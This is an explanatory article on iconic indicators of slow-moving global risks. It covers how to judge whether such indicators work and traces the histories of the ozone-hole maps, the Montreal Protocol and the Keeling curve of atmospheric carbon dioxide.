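# Iconic indicators of slow-moving global risks, from the Keeling curve to COVID case counts

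## What is an indicator of a slow-moving risk, and how can one tell whether it works?

A risk indicator is a measured quantity, or a picture of one, that represents the state of a risk. A few indicators become iconic, meaning that non-specialists recognise them and use them as symbols of the whole risk. Examples include maps of the ozone hole over Antarctica, where the ozone layer has thinned, the Keeling curve of carbon dioxide in the air, the "hockey stick" graph of past temperatures, the blue-to-red warming stripes, the mushroom cloud of a nuclear explosion, and the dashboards of daily COVID-19 cases.

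Indicators matter most for diffuse risks, which fall on many people, places and years at once, so no single event makes the danger visible as it does in a house fire. Climate change is a diffuse risk. Friedlingstein, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Global Carbon Budget 2025* that every 180 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide warm the planet by about 0.1 °C. The world will emit some 43.3 billion tonnes in 2026, according to the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026*. A year of driving, heating, steelmaking and forest clearing therefore adds roughly 0.024 °C, which is too little for anybody to feel.

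*Hiding in Plain Sight* (Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard, 2020) calls a slow-moving threat a creeping crisis, one that incubates for a long time and has no clear beginning or end. Such a crisis may go unnoticed, but it may also persist after nearly everyone agrees that it is urgent, so making a risk visible can be only part of addressing it.

### Four kinds of stand-in

An indicator of a slow-moving risk is something observable that stands in for a risk nobody can see directly. The simplest kind is a measured series. Charles David Keeling, a scientist at the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, began sampling the air at the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii in 1958 and recorded 313 parts per million (ppm) of carbon dioxide on 29 March. By May 2026 the figure had reached 432.00 ppm, according to UC San Diego's *Annual Carbon Dioxide Peak Reaches 432 Parts per Million* (2026). A measured series can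 be checked because a second group can repeat the measurement. NOAA, the US government's ocean and atmosphere agency, keeps an independent record and got 432.3 ppm for the same month. The difference of 0.3 ppm is about a sixth of the 1.8 ppm rise that both teams observed over the previous year.

An image of the harm shows what could happen but, unlike an indicator, doesn't show whether the risk is growing. Anyone can recognize a nuclear explosion in a photograph of a mushroom cloud without an axis label, but the photograph stays the same whether the world holds a hundred warheads or ten thousand.

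Other images are schematic drawings without data, such as the "flatten the curve" picture of early 2020. It shows a tall, narrow hump, a low, wide one, and a line for hospital capacity. The humps illustrate how slowing an infection's spread reduces the number of people who need a bed at the same time. A viewer can learn the reason for staying at home from the picture, but not how full the hospitals currently are.

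The Doomsday Clock is a scale that experts set by judgement, with midnight standing for catastrophe. It was introduced in 1947 by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine and website that Manhattan Project scientists helped to found in 1945. The Bulletin's Science and Security Board sets the hands each year after consulting a group of sponsors that includes eight Nobel laureates. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) gives the board's reasons for the latest setting, the closest to midnight so far, which include nuclear weapons, climate change and biological threats. The hands move according to whether governments took steps against those threats, as UChicago News' *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026) explains, so the reading mixes the size of the danger with the quality of the response. No instrument could confirm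 the setting, and a different panel of equal expertise might have chosen 60 seconds or 200.

Strictly, only the measured series fits the definition of an indicator. But the Bulletin calls its Clock an indicator, and the cloud and the humps serve a similar purpose in public discussion, so the looser use is hard to avoid. The kinds also overlap, since the ozone-hole map is a set of measurements drawn as a picture, and the warming stripes are a temperature record without its numbers.

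### Stocks, flows and the chain from cause to harm

Many slow risks are easy to misread because they build up. A *stock* is an accumulated amount, and a *flow* is the rate at which something adds to or drains it. The water in a bathtub is a stock, while the water running in from the tap or out through the drain is a flow. New infections per day are a flow, and occupied hospital beds are a stock.

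For carbon dioxide, the budget that Friedlingstein and colleagues drew up gives the size of the tap, the drain and the tub. (They count in tonnes of carbon; the figures here are in tonnes of carbon dioxide.)

| Part of the bathtub | What it is | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Tap | Emissions from fossil fuels, cement and land use, 2015–2024 | about 41 billion tonnes a year |
| Drain | Uptake by the ocean (about 12) and by the land (about 9) | about 21 billion tonnes a year |
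| Rise in the water | What stays in the air | about 20 billion tonnes a year, or 2.6 ppm |
| Water in the tub | Carbon dioxide in the air in 2024 | about 3,300 billion tonnes, up from some 2,160 billion in 1750 |

Suppose annual CO2 emissions fall by a tenth, to 37 billion tonnes. If oceans and land keep absorbing CO2 at the same rate, the amount in the atmosphere still rises, by 16 billion tonnes a year instead of 20. It stops rising only when emissions fall to the rate of absorption, which means cutting them by about half.

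In practice, the amount of carbon that nature absorbs also varies from year to year. In 2024, under the influence of El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, the land took up less carbon than usual and the CO2 concentration rose by a record 3.7 ppm. Fossil emissions grew by only 1.1% that year, so the jump was not a good measure of human efforts to cut emissions.

The Global Carbon Project projects that fossil CO2 emissions will fall by 0.4% in 2026, with a range from a 1.5% fall to a 0.6% rise (Carbon Brief, *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026*, 2026). But peat fires and forest degradation in south-east Asia are pushing up emissions from land use, so total emissions are projected to rise from 42.8 to 43.3 billion tonnes, and the average CO2 concentration to reach 427.7 ppm. Someone who saw only the headline about fossil fuels and someone who saw only the Keeling curve would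 get opposite impressions from correct numbers.

Accumulation is one step in a longer sequence. An *activity*, such as burning oil in an engine, produces an *emission*. Emissions lead to an *accumulation* in the air, which causes a *physical change*, in this case warming. Scientists attribute 1.36 °C of warming by 2024 to human activity. The physical change then causes *harm*. According to the Bulletin's statement, Europe has had more than 60,000 heat-related deaths in three of the last four years.

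A *cause-showing* indicator, such as a graph of carbon dioxide, tracks what produces the harm. A *harm-showing* indicator, such as a count of deaths, tracks the harm itself. Temperature graphs and the ozone map fall between the two, because a warmer planet or a thinner ozone layer is damage to a physical system and also a cause of damage to people's bodies. An indicator's place in the sequence from cause to harm largely determines its *lead time*, the interval between a change in the indicator and the harm it warns of. A carbon dioxide graph can give decades of notice, compared with none for a death count, but it shows viewers nothing that looks like an injury.

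### Salience and risk perception

*Salience* is how readily a risk comes to mind and holds attention. It need not match the size of the risk, and news coverage gives a rough idea of how large the mismatch can be. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from* compares causes of death in the United States in 2023 with the coverage that newspapers and broadcasters gave them. The comparison leaves out about a quarter of all US deaths. Terrorism accounted for less than 0.001% of the deaths included and 18% of the *New York Times*' coverage of deaths, while heart disease accounted for 29% of the deaths and 4.1% of the coverage. Homicide made up under 1% of deaths and 52% of the coverage on Fox News. The Annenberg School for Communication's *How News Coverage Distorts America's Leading Causes of Death* reports that Calvin Isch, a doctoral candidate, also found that coverage underrepresents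 chronic illness. Coverage is only a proxy for salience, because it measures what editors put in front of people, and readers may have other things on their minds.

*Risk perception* is how likely and how serious people judge a harm to be, and researchers usually measure it with survey scales. A person who tells a pollster that climate change is very serious and then doesn't think about it for a month has high risk perception, but the issue has low salience for them.

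Risk perception also has several components, which can change differently over time. Johnson, Mayorga and Kim (2023), in *Americans' COVID-19 risk perceptions and risk perception predictors changed over time*, asked separately about the risk to respondents and their families, the risk to the United States and the world, feelings such as dread, and the number of infections and deaths that people expected. The ratings generally rose over fourteen months, but the measures followed different paths. In earlier panels by the same group, Americans came to see the Ebola outbreak of 2014–2015 as less dangerous to the country, while their sense of personal danger did not change. During Zika, both fell. A claim that an image "raised risk perception" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whose risk people were asked about.

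### Five things that "it worked" can mean

People who call an indicator a success may mean that it had any of five effects. Each effect needs its own evidence, and the two most common research designs, experiments that show people an image once and historical case studies, provide evidence about different effects.

| Effect | Evidence for it | Experiment with one viewing | Historical case study |
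|---|---|---|---|
| People recognise it | Polls; appearances in the press and in protest | No: fame takes years | Yes |
| People read it correctly | Comprehension questions; drawing tasks | Yes | Rarely: few records of what viewers understood |
| People judge the risk higher | Survey scales | Yes, for the minutes after viewing | Only if someone ran polls at the time |
| People intend or do something different | Stated plans; sales, travel, votes | Mostly stated plans | Sometimes, with the cause in doubt |
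| Policy changes | Laws, treaties, budgets | No | Yes, with the cause in doubt |

People can stop at any of these steps, and can recognize an indicator without reading it correctly. The Bulletin describes its Clock as "universally recognized", which is its own estimate, though a believable one. But a person can know the Clock well and still mistake 85 seconds to midnight for a forecast. People also misread graphs of real quantities. Dubey's *How clear and simple data visualizations bring the climate crisis home* notes that viewers of the standard graphs of future climate often confuse uncertainty about how much people will emit with uncertainty in the climate models. Even highly educated people misjudge the bathtub and underestimate how far emissions must fall, as John Sterman of MIT and Linda Booth Sweeney found, according to MIT News.

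Reading a chart correctly does not guarantee alarm either, and the way the chart presents a trend can change how serious the trend seems. Dubey and colleagues at Princeton told more than 2,000 participants about a fictional town and its changing winters. Some saw a chart of average winter temperature, which rose gradually, and others saw a chart of whether the town's lake froze each year. Both charts reflected the same warming trend, but the people who saw the lake chart rated the effect of climate change on the town as more severe.

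Acting on a risk may also change how people judge it. Johnson and colleagues set out two hypotheses from earlier work, that people who feel at risk take precautions and that people who take precautions then feel less at risk. If both are true, a survey taken on a single day may find little relation between worry and precaution, or even a negative one, although worry did move people to act. Some worried people also do nothing because they know of nothing useful to do.

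Even when an indicator prompts private action, politics affects whether policy follows. The Bulletin wrote in January 2026 that Russia, China, the United States and other major countries had responded to its previous warning by becoming more aggressive. However famous the Clock is, it had not brought about the policies its makers wanted. Policy can also change without public attention. The Mauna Loa readings feed into a global reference network that policymakers use as a benchmark, according to UC San Diego. Officials can act on that network's data even if voters have never seen the graph.

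### What an experiment can test, and what history can

The two groups in the lake experiment saw different charts, so the chart most likely explains the difference in their ratings. Using a fictional town also helps, because participants have no prior opinions about it, but it is a weakness too, because nobody lives there or has to pay for its recovery. Participants looked at the chart because a researcher showed it to them, whereas newspaper readers can skip it. They rated only severity, so the experiment doesn't show whether the chart would have changed anyone's vote a month later. Averages can also hide differences between viewers. Dubey cites a study in which colouring rising temperatures red increased support for climate action among liberal viewers, which doesn't show that red has this effect on viewers in general.

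Surveying the same people repeatedly fixes some of this. Johnson and colleagues surveyed an online panel of Americans six times between February 2020 and April 2021, which let them track changes in individuals instead of comparing different people. Many participants dropped out, with 2,004 answering the first wave and 866 the fifth. Cases and deaths also kept rising throughout the study, so the researchers could not test whether worry subsides when they fall.

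Only history can show whether an image became famous over decades, or whether a treaty followed it, but it can't show what would have happened without the image. The Bulletin complains that governments ignored the Clock, but they might have behaved still worse had it never existed. In 2026, the Keeling curve set a record in May, and fossil emissions are on course to dip. The Global Carbon Project attributes the dip to the growth of wind and solar power and the conflict in Iran, and Carbon Brief traces the fall in oil emissions to the energy shock that followed the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. A historian who knew only about the record and the dip might credit the curve instead.

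Case studies also tend to start from images that became famous, and rarely cover graphs that the public ignored. Even if every famous indicator had a sharp visual break, for example, the forgotten ones may have had sharp breaks just as often, and nobody can tell without finding and checking them.

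## Why did the ozone hole catch public attention, and what did it do for the Montreal Protocol?

The ozone layer, in the stratosphere roughly 11 to 50 kilometres up, absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. Where the layer thins, more of that radiation reaches the ground, causing skin cancer, cataracts and damage to crops. In May 1985 British scientists reported that the layer over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the treaty under which the world has phased out most of the chemicals responsible. No other famous risk indicator was followed so quickly by a successful treaty, and many people credit the picture of the hole. At least part of that claim can be checked against the dates of the discovery and the negotiations.

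### From a row of readings to a hole

Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin worked for the British Antarctic Survey, which had measured ozone from its station at Halley Bay since the late 1950s. Their instrument, the Dobson spectrophotometer, compares sunlight at two ultraviolet wavelengths, one that ozone absorbs strongly and one that it absorbs weakly. The dimmer the first is relative to the second, the more ozone is overhead. Scientists report the result in Dobson units, 100 of which equal the amount of ozone that would make a layer 1 millimetre deep at standard temperature and pressure (NOAA, 2026).

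In the late 1950s and the 1960s, ozone over Halley Bay averaged around 300 units, or 3 millimetres, in October, which is spring in Antarctica. By 1984 the October average was about 200. Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin reported this drop in *Nature* on 16 May 1985 and suggested that the cause was chlorine from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans, refrigerators and foams. Atmospheric models had predicted a slow loss over many decades, with no unusual loss over the pole.

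NASA already had evidence of the same loss. Its Nimbus-7 satellite had measured ozone over Antarctica since late 1978, but the processing software flagged values below 180 units as probable errors, because nobody had ever recorded ozone so low. The flagged values stayed in the archive, contrary to the popular story that NASA's computers discarded them, and NASA scientists were already puzzling over them when the British paper came out. In 1986 they published a satellite record showing that the loss extended over an area about the size of the continent. The record was only a few years long, but it covered the whole region, while Halley Bay's nearly thirty years of readings came from one spot.

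The satellite maps also changed what the finding looked like. A graph of October averages slopes downwards, while a false-colour map, on which each colour stands for a range of numbers, shows a patch with an edge around it. The position of that edge depends on the threshold chosen. NASA's *2026 Antarctic OMPS and MERRA-2 Ozone* (2026) defines the hole as the region south of 40°S with less than 220 Dobson units, and a limit of 200 would make every hole on record smaller. Mapmakers also choose the colours. The 2025 map reproduced in Kovac's *The hole in the ozone layer is healing* (2026) shows moderate losses in orange and severe ones in red. According to *Is there a hole in the ozone layer of your climate change?*, an article in the Spanish magazine *Mètode*, the image that stayed in popular memory was a huge blue, almost black spot over the South Pole. The article cites qualitative studies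 in which many people mistook that graphic, built from numerical data, for a view of something real.

The ozone hole always contains some ozone. At its lowest in 2026, on 17 October, ozone above NOAA's South Pole station measured 105 Dobson units, equivalent to a layer about a millimetre thick at surface pressure.

The shape on the maps reflects a real pattern in the atmosphere. CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet radiation breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. During the polar winter, a ring of strong winds called the polar vortex traps very cold air over Antarctica, and clouds form in it. Reactions on the cloud particles turn the chlorine into forms that destroy ozone once the sun returns in spring. Later in the season the vortex breaks up, ozone-rich air flows in from outside, and the hole closes until the following year. Because the vortex isolates the air inside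 it, ozone drops steeply near the vortex's edge. Drawing the hole's boundary at 220 Dobson units makes that drop look more abrupt than it is.

### Shields, rays and spray cans

In *Knowledge, ignorance and the popular culture* (2000), the sociologist Sheldon Ungar compared public responses to the ozone hole and climate change. He thought two things had helped people learn about ozone.

One reason the ozone hole caught public attention was that it had a "bridging metaphor", an idea from popular culture that people can apply to a scientific problem. The metaphor was penetration, with harmful rays coming through a hole in the shield that protects the Earth. Anyone who had watched the starship *Enterprise* lose its shields could follow this without knowing any chemistry. The closest metaphor for climate change was the greenhouse, which suggests a warm place where plants do well.

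Ungar also attributes the attention to a "hot crisis", a sense of immediate and concrete risk with everyday relevance. The rays that came through the hole could cause skin cancer, a familiar and frightening disease. People could also do something about it right away, by putting on sunscreen or not buying spray cans. In Ungar's view, climate change had neither advantage and remained in a public limbo. He was describing the public of the 1990s, and far more people have heard of climate change since.

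Ozone depletion and climate change differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show that the metaphor made the difference. Shanklin gave his own explanation twenty-five years after the discovery, in a *Nature* piece quoted in *Why the Ozone Hole Prompted Global Action—and Why Climate Change Hasn't* (Moseman, 2010). He agreed with Ungar that the hole sounded threatening and that the link with cancer mattered. But he stressed that nobody was asking the public to live very differently: "There was a problem, and something could be done about it." Farman, interviewed by the BBC that week, blamed the slow response to climate change on politicians who failed to lead, and partly on scientists who had not taken specific criticisms seriously enough. If either man is right, a better metaphor would not have done much to speed up the response to climate change.

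The timing is also a problem for Ungar's argument, at least if it is read as an argument about the picture. Public alarm about ozone began in the mid-1970s, when scientists first warned about CFCs and American shoppers began to give up spray cans. That was about ten years before the public could see a hole on a map. The story of a damaged shield was frightening enough without the map, which probably helped people see that the damage had actually occurred.

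The sense of personal danger also rested partly on a misunderstanding of where the hole was. *The Skeptics vs. the Ozone Hole*, an essay hosted by the University of Arizona, gives the peak losses of the 1990s as 70% over Antarctica in spring, 10–15% over New Zealand in summer, 8% over Australia in summer, and 3% worldwide over the year. New Zealanders and Australians had good reason to worry about their skin. Viewers in Chicago or Hamburg, however, were connecting a 70% loss over a nearly uninhabited continent with a personal risk that came from a much smaller loss overhead.

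### What the metaphor cost

A memorable picture can also teach people something false. In Spain, 59% of respondents in 2000 agreed that climate change is a consequence of the hole in the ozone layer. By 2013 the figure was 71.1%, according to the *Mètode* article, although climate scientists had spent those years explaining the real causes. Skeptical Science's *75% of Americans want to see climate change taught in schools* reports a survey in which 73% of Americans thought the ozone hole contributed at least a little to climate change.

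The *Mètode* article attributes the mistake to the order in which the public learned of the two problems. People heard about ozone first, and when they later heard about another atmospheric problem that was also caused by humans and involved the sun, they applied what they already knew. If the ozone layer is a shield with a hole in it, it is sensible to infer that the hole lets in more sunlight, which warms the planet. The confusion extends to the harm, since much of the Spanish public regards cancer as the main health threat from climate change.

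Some of the rise in the Spanish figures may come from a change of method, because a government research centre ran the 2000 survey and a private foundation sponsored the later ones. The 2013 survey was solid, with 1,300 door-to-door interviews and a margin of error of 2.7 points. But it asked people whether they agreed with a statement, and some people will agree with a plausible statement they would never have thought of themselves. The belief is also close to something true, because CFCs are greenhouse gases, though they contribute much less to warming than carbon dioxide does.

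It is unclear how much harm this confusion does. Someone who blames global warming on the ozone hole might reasonably think that giving up spray cans has solved the problem. The *Mètode* article, however, suggests that the belief matters little to whether people act on climate change. The ozone hole clearly achieved recognition, one of the five effects people may have in mind when they say an indicator worked, but many of the people who recognised it misunderstood it.

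### Did the picture produce the treaty?

Popular accounts often present the discovery of the ozone hole and the treaty as a single story. Moseman credits the discovery with setting off what may be the best-organised international response to any environmental crisis. The *Mètode* article attributes the political consensus behind the treaty to public alarm, and that alarm largely to the image of the hole and the link with cancer. A timeline shows how much of this can be right.

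| Date | Event | What scientists knew about the hole |
|---|---|---|
| June 1974 | Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland publish the theory that CFCs release chlorine in the stratosphere and that the chlorine destroys ozone | Nothing |
| 1978 | The United States bans CFCs in most spray cans; Sweden, Norway and Canada take similar steps at about the same time | Nothing |
| 22 March 1985 | Governments adopt the Vienna Convention, which sets no limit on any chemical | Farman's group has its readings but has not published them |
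| 16 May 1985 | *Nature* publishes the Halley Bay readings | It exists; the cause is in dispute |
| December 1986 | Governments open formal talks on binding limits | NASA has confirmed its size; the cause is in dispute |
| 16 September 1987 | 24 countries and the European Community sign the Montreal Protocol, which is to halve CFC use by the end of the century | The cause is still in dispute |
| 30 September 1987 | Scientists release the first results of research flights into the hole | The evidence points strongly to chlorine |
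| June 1990 | Members of the treaty agree in London to end CFC production by 2000 | The cause is settled |

The image can't have started the process, because several governments had restricted spray cans on the strength of a theory seven years before the hole became public. The Vienna Convention came before the announcement too. WMO, the United Nations' weather agency, describes it as a framework for cooperation in research, observation and assessment, but the delegates also asked for a protocol with binding controls, by 1987 if possible. They set that schedule two months before the *Nature* paper, and the Montreal Protocol met it.

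The negotiators also could not point to the hole as proof that CFCs were destroying ozone. In 1987 some scientists thought that ozone-poor air was rising from below, and others blamed nitrogen compounds that the solar cycle had produced. To decide between the explanations, NASA and its partners flew research aircraft from Punta Arenas, Chile, into the Antarctic polar vortex that August and September. The instruments measured ozone and chlorine monoxide, which forms when a chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone. Ozone fell where chlorine monoxide rose sharply, as the CFC theory predicted and the other two did not. The first results came out two weeks after the protocol's signing.

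Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, emphasizes this order of events in his book *Ozone Diplomacy*. By his account, the delegates deliberately set the hole aside because its cause was unknown and their models had not predicted it. He credits American leadership, the United Nations Environment Programme, the scientists who worked with the diplomats, and the eventual cooperation of industry. A negotiator has some reason to credit negotiation, but the dates support his account. The sociologist Reiner Grundmann argues that the ozone treaty didn't depend on scientific consensus. He gives more weight to countries that were willing to lead and to networks of scientists, officials and campaigners.

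There is a case that the ozone hole helped bring about the Montreal Protocol. Talks on controls had failed at Vienna in March 1985. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted other countries to ban CFCs in spray cans as they had done, while the European Community preferred a cap on production capacity. Thirty months later, both sides agreed to cut CFCs by half. News of the hole came out between the two meetings, and every delegate had heard it. The political scientist Karen Litfin takes roughly this view in *Ozone Discourses*. She thinks that the hole, though not officially part of the talks, made arguments for precaution sound more reasonable.

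But industry's position also changed in the same thirty months. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, came out in favour of international limits in September 1986. According to the *Mètode* article, only a few companies made the gases, some substitutes already existed, and the same companies stood to profit from developing more. Industry's change of mind fits the dates about as well as public alarm does, and it is impossible to know how the negotiations would have gone without the hole.

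The ozone hole more plausibly contributed to the strengthening of the Montreal Protocol than to its adoption. The 1987 text called for a cut of one half, and the London agreement of 1990 turned that into a phase-out. *The Skeptics vs. the Ozone Hole* counts four amendments in the 1990s and describes them as a response to worsening losses. By 1990, however, governments had the aircraft results as well as the maps, and a 1988 report of ozone loss over the populated middle latitudes of the northern hemisphere. Even for the later changes, it is hard to say what the maps did that a plain graph of the Halley Bay readings, backed by the same chemistry, would not have done.

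### The hole in 2025 and 2026

The ozone hole is still used as an indicator, and its last two seasons show how it behaves now that the Montreal Protocol is in place. The 2025 figures come from NASA (2025) and the 2026 figures from NOAA.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average area, 7 September to 13 October | 18.71 million km² | 25 million km² |
| Largest area on one day | 22.86 million km² (9 September) | 27.1 million km² (18 September) |
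| Rank | Fifth smallest since 1992 | Seventh largest in 48 years |

The ozone hole's average area grew by a third in one year because of the weather. The atmospheric waves that usually weaken the polar vortex were unusually weak in August and September 2026, so the vortex stayed large and the conditions for ozone loss covered a wider area. Ozone-depleting chemicals did not cause the increase, since their amount in the Antarctic stratosphere has fallen by about a third since 2000, relative to the level before the hole appeared. Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research, estimated that the 2026 hole could have been one to two million square miles larger with the chlorine levels of 2000.

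All of this is hard to see from the maps alone. The largest seasonal average on record is 26.6 million km², from 2006 (IT-Online, *2025 ozone hole ranks as 5th-smallest since 1992*, 2025). The 2026 hole reached 94% of that, nearly four decades after the treaty. But area is only one measure of the damage. The Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that serves the treaty, notes that ozone levels inside the 2026 hole stayed higher than in the worst years of the early 2000s. The mass of missing ozone peaked at 36.7 million tons in 2025, compared with an average of 50.1 million tons for 1990–2010 (WMO, 2026).

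Rankings need the same caution because they depend on the starting year. The 2025 hole was the fifth smallest since 1992 but the 14th smallest in the whole satellite record, according to NASA. Most of the smaller ones date from before 1992, when the hole was still growing.

The expected date of recovery has moved later. In 2002 scientists expected the hole to disappear by about 2050. The most recent full assessment, from 2022, expects Antarctic ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2066, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025). The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) projects recovery by the 2070s. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports research suggesting that space debris, together with emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw materials, could delay recovery by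 up to a decade. The next full assessment, due at the end of 2026, may change the 2066 estimate.

### Seven properties to look for elsewhere

The history suggests seven properties that could explain why the ozone hole caught public attention and why governments could act on the risk behind it. Because they come from one success, they are hypotheses to test on other indicators.

1. *Single picture.* One map shows the state of the risk, and a viewer can take it in without reading an axis or knowing what a Dobson unit is.

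2. *Sharp change.* The map has an edge, and the readings behind it fell below anything that scientists had recorded before. A slow decline of a few per cent would have offered neither.

3. *Personal harm.* Skin cancer connected a patch of sky over Antarctica with the viewer's own body, even though most viewers lived a long way from the worst of the loss.

4. *Named cause.* People could blame a particular family of gases, a product in the bathroom cabinet, and a small number of companies that made the gases.

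5. *Available remedy.* Shoppers could give up spray cans at almost no cost, and manufacturers could switch to substitutes and sell those instead.

6. *Trusted measurement.* A British ground station and an American satellite found the same loss by different methods, and neither group sold CFCs or their replacements.

7. *Visible response.* Chlorine is falling and the hole is slowly shrinking on average, though a year like 2026 can hide the trend. Nobody had seen any recovery in 1987, so this property can't explain the signing, but it may help to explain why countries have kept to the treaty.

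## How did the Keeling curve become a symbol of climate change?

The Keeling curve, like the ozone record from Halley Bay, comes from a remote station where scientists have repeated one measurement for decades. The ozone map has an edge around a dark patch. The Keeling curve is only a wavy line that slopes steadily upwards. Even so, Somerville (2025), in *The Keeling Curve*, calls it the most famous graph in all of Earth science. (He works at UC San Diego, as Keeling did.)

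### What the instruments at Mauna Loa record

In the 1950s Roger Revelle, the director of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, came to believe that carbon dioxide was building up in the air, and he hired Charles David Keeling to find out. Keeling began in March 1958 with infrared gas analysers at sites in Hawaii, Antarctica and California. These instruments measure how much infrared light the carbon dioxide in an air sample absorbs. The results are reported as carbon dioxide molecules per million molecules of dry air (ppm), so 400 ppm means 0.04% of the air. Scripps also tests bottled air samples from Mauna Loa. Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *Maunaloa research station, vital to global CO2 data, could close* (2025) describes how Scripps staff in San Diego chill the samples with liquid nitrogen until the carbon dioxide freezes out as a small white dot.

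Keeling wanted air that no nearby forest or city had altered. The Mauna Loa observatory stands 3,397 metres up a volcano, on bare lava, and NASA's *The Keeling Curve* (2005) attributes its clean readings to its distance from dense vegetation and towns. Some local air still reaches the instruments, so NOAA uses only hours with "background" conditions in its monthly averages, as its *Trends in CO2, CH4, N2O, SF6* (2026) explains. The site has worked well. Its 2025 average was 427.0 ppm, against 426.8 ppm worldwide, according to the UN weather agency's figures in The Straits Times' *Greenhouse gases hit record highs, further rise expected with El Nino* (2026).

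The yearly sawtooth in the curve comes from plants. In the northern spring and summer, plants take up carbon dioxide as they grow, and the level falls from a peak in May to a low around September. In autumn and winter, dead leaves and stems release the gas as they decay, and the level climbs again. The northern seasons dominate because most of the world's land is in the northern hemisphere. In 2025 the monthly average fell 6.1 ppm, from 430.2 ppm in May to 424.1 ppm in September, according to *Mauna Loa carbon dioxide forecast for 2026* by Betts, Jones and colleagues, published by the Met Office, Britain's weather service.

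Beneath its seasonal sawtooth, the curve has risen from 313 ppm at the first reading in March 1958 to 432.0 ppm in May 2026. By July 2026 the average had dropped to 429.12 ppm, as it does every summer, but it was still 1.25 ppm above July 2025. The rise has also sped up, averaging 0.86 ppm a year in the 1960s, 1.58 in the 1980s, 2.41 in the 2010s and 2.61 from 2020 to 2025.

The curve alone does not show where the extra carbon dioxide came from. *Behind the Curve* (2015), a post on the science blog The Last Word on Nothing, recounts how Keeling and his colleagues used chemical tests to trace it to fossil fuels. Their finding is supported by the fact that people have emitted more than enough carbon dioxide to account for the whole increase. Viewers need some of this background to see human influence in the curve.

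### Which came first, the picture or the concern?

The usual account is that the curve alerted scientists and then the public after Keeling published his first results around 1960. His son Ralph, who now runs the Scripps measurements, gives a careful version of this account in *Donald Trump's war on climate science has staggering implications* (Keeling, 2025). He writes that by the 1960s the readings gave the first unequivocal evidence that carbon dioxide from fossil fuels was accumulating. In 1965 a report led by Revelle warned President Lyndon Johnson about the buildup. The lengthening record inspired the researchers who showed in the late 1970s that significant warming would follow. When the elder Keeling died in 2005, the director of Scripps said that his measurements had "set the stage" for today's concerns.

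The science writer Tim Flannery called the Keeling curve the *Silent Spring* of climate change, after the 1962 book on pesticides that many people credit with starting the modern environmental movement. *Touched by the Keeling Curve* (2025), a tribute on Legal Planet, praises Keeling for an image that shows both the breathing of the northern hemisphere's plants and the scale of human impact. It adds that the trend was already clear in Keeling's 1960 paper.

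*Multiplicity and the making of "simple and unambiguous"* (2026), a paper for a joint meeting of two history of science societies in Edinburgh, disputes this story, arguing that the Keeling curve emerged as a distinctive chart with that name only in the 1980s. In the 1960s and 1970s, most graphs of the data looked unremarkable, and viewers could not have identified them without a label. Politicians saw the data in discussions of climate and energy, but usually in a form that hardly resembled today's wavy, climbing line.

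According to the paper, the name came before the standard picture. In the 1980s, geochemists used the carbon dioxide record to calibrate their models of how carbon moves between air, sea and land. In passing, they began to call many different plots of "Keeling's observations" "the Keeling curve". The name turned a collection of data into a single object, which scientists cited both as a reason to worry about the climate and as an explanation of why people had begun to worry. Later, a journalist who wanted to convey certainty and inspire action printed the rising line alone, without the scientific work that had made the data useful. On this account, concern about the climate helped produce the image that is now credited with causing that concern.

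The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because one is largely about Keeling's data and the other about the graph. Revelle's 1965 report could draw on the readings whether or not the graph had a name. The readings may well have persuaded specialists in the 1960s, with the graph becoming a public symbol twenty years later. But if the Edinburgh paper is right, the famous image can't have started public concern, because it did not yet exist in a recognisable form. Conference papers get less scrutiny than journal articles, but this one's main claim is easy to check against the graphs in old reports and newspapers. Public concern about ozone also came before the image, as shoppers gave up spray cans about a decade before the first map of the ozone hole.

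### Neckties, plaques and budgets

By the early twenty-first century the curve had become an emblem. People wear it on neckties and lapel pins. Mauna Loa has a brass plaque that shows it, and visitors to the National Academies in Washington can see it in the lobby, beside Darwin's finches and the structure of DNA. In 2015 the American Chemical Society made it a National Historic Chemical Landmark. However, Scientific American's *Revisiting a Climate Data Viz Icon* (2017), which reprints a post written for that occasion, describes it as less well known than the hockey-stick graph, perhaps because people relate to temperature more easily than to carbon dioxide.

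The curve climbs so steadily that it has mostly made news by passing round numbers. In May 2013 the carbon dioxide level reached 400 ppm for the first time in at least 800,000 years. This gave editors a date to run the story, although nothing physical changes at 400 ppm and the seasonal cycle took the level back below it that summer. The monthly average passed 430 ppm in May 2025. "It's sad," said Ralph Keeling in Scripps Institution of Oceanography's *Annual Carbon Dioxide Peak Passes Another Milestone* (2025). The public may tire of such milestones.

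Funding cuts and a volcanic eruption have disrupted the measurements behind the curve. In 1963 the US government cut the budget of the Weather Bureau, which then ran the observatory, and Keeling had to appeal to the National Science Foundation to save his programme. The money still ran out for three months in the spring of 1964, leaving a permanent gap in the curve. Keeling wrote in 1998 that he had learned that such programmes "have no particular priority in the funding world", even when their value lies mainly in their continuity. In November 2022 lava from Mauna Loa buried more than a mile of the access road, and the scientists took their readings on nearby Maunakea until July 2023.

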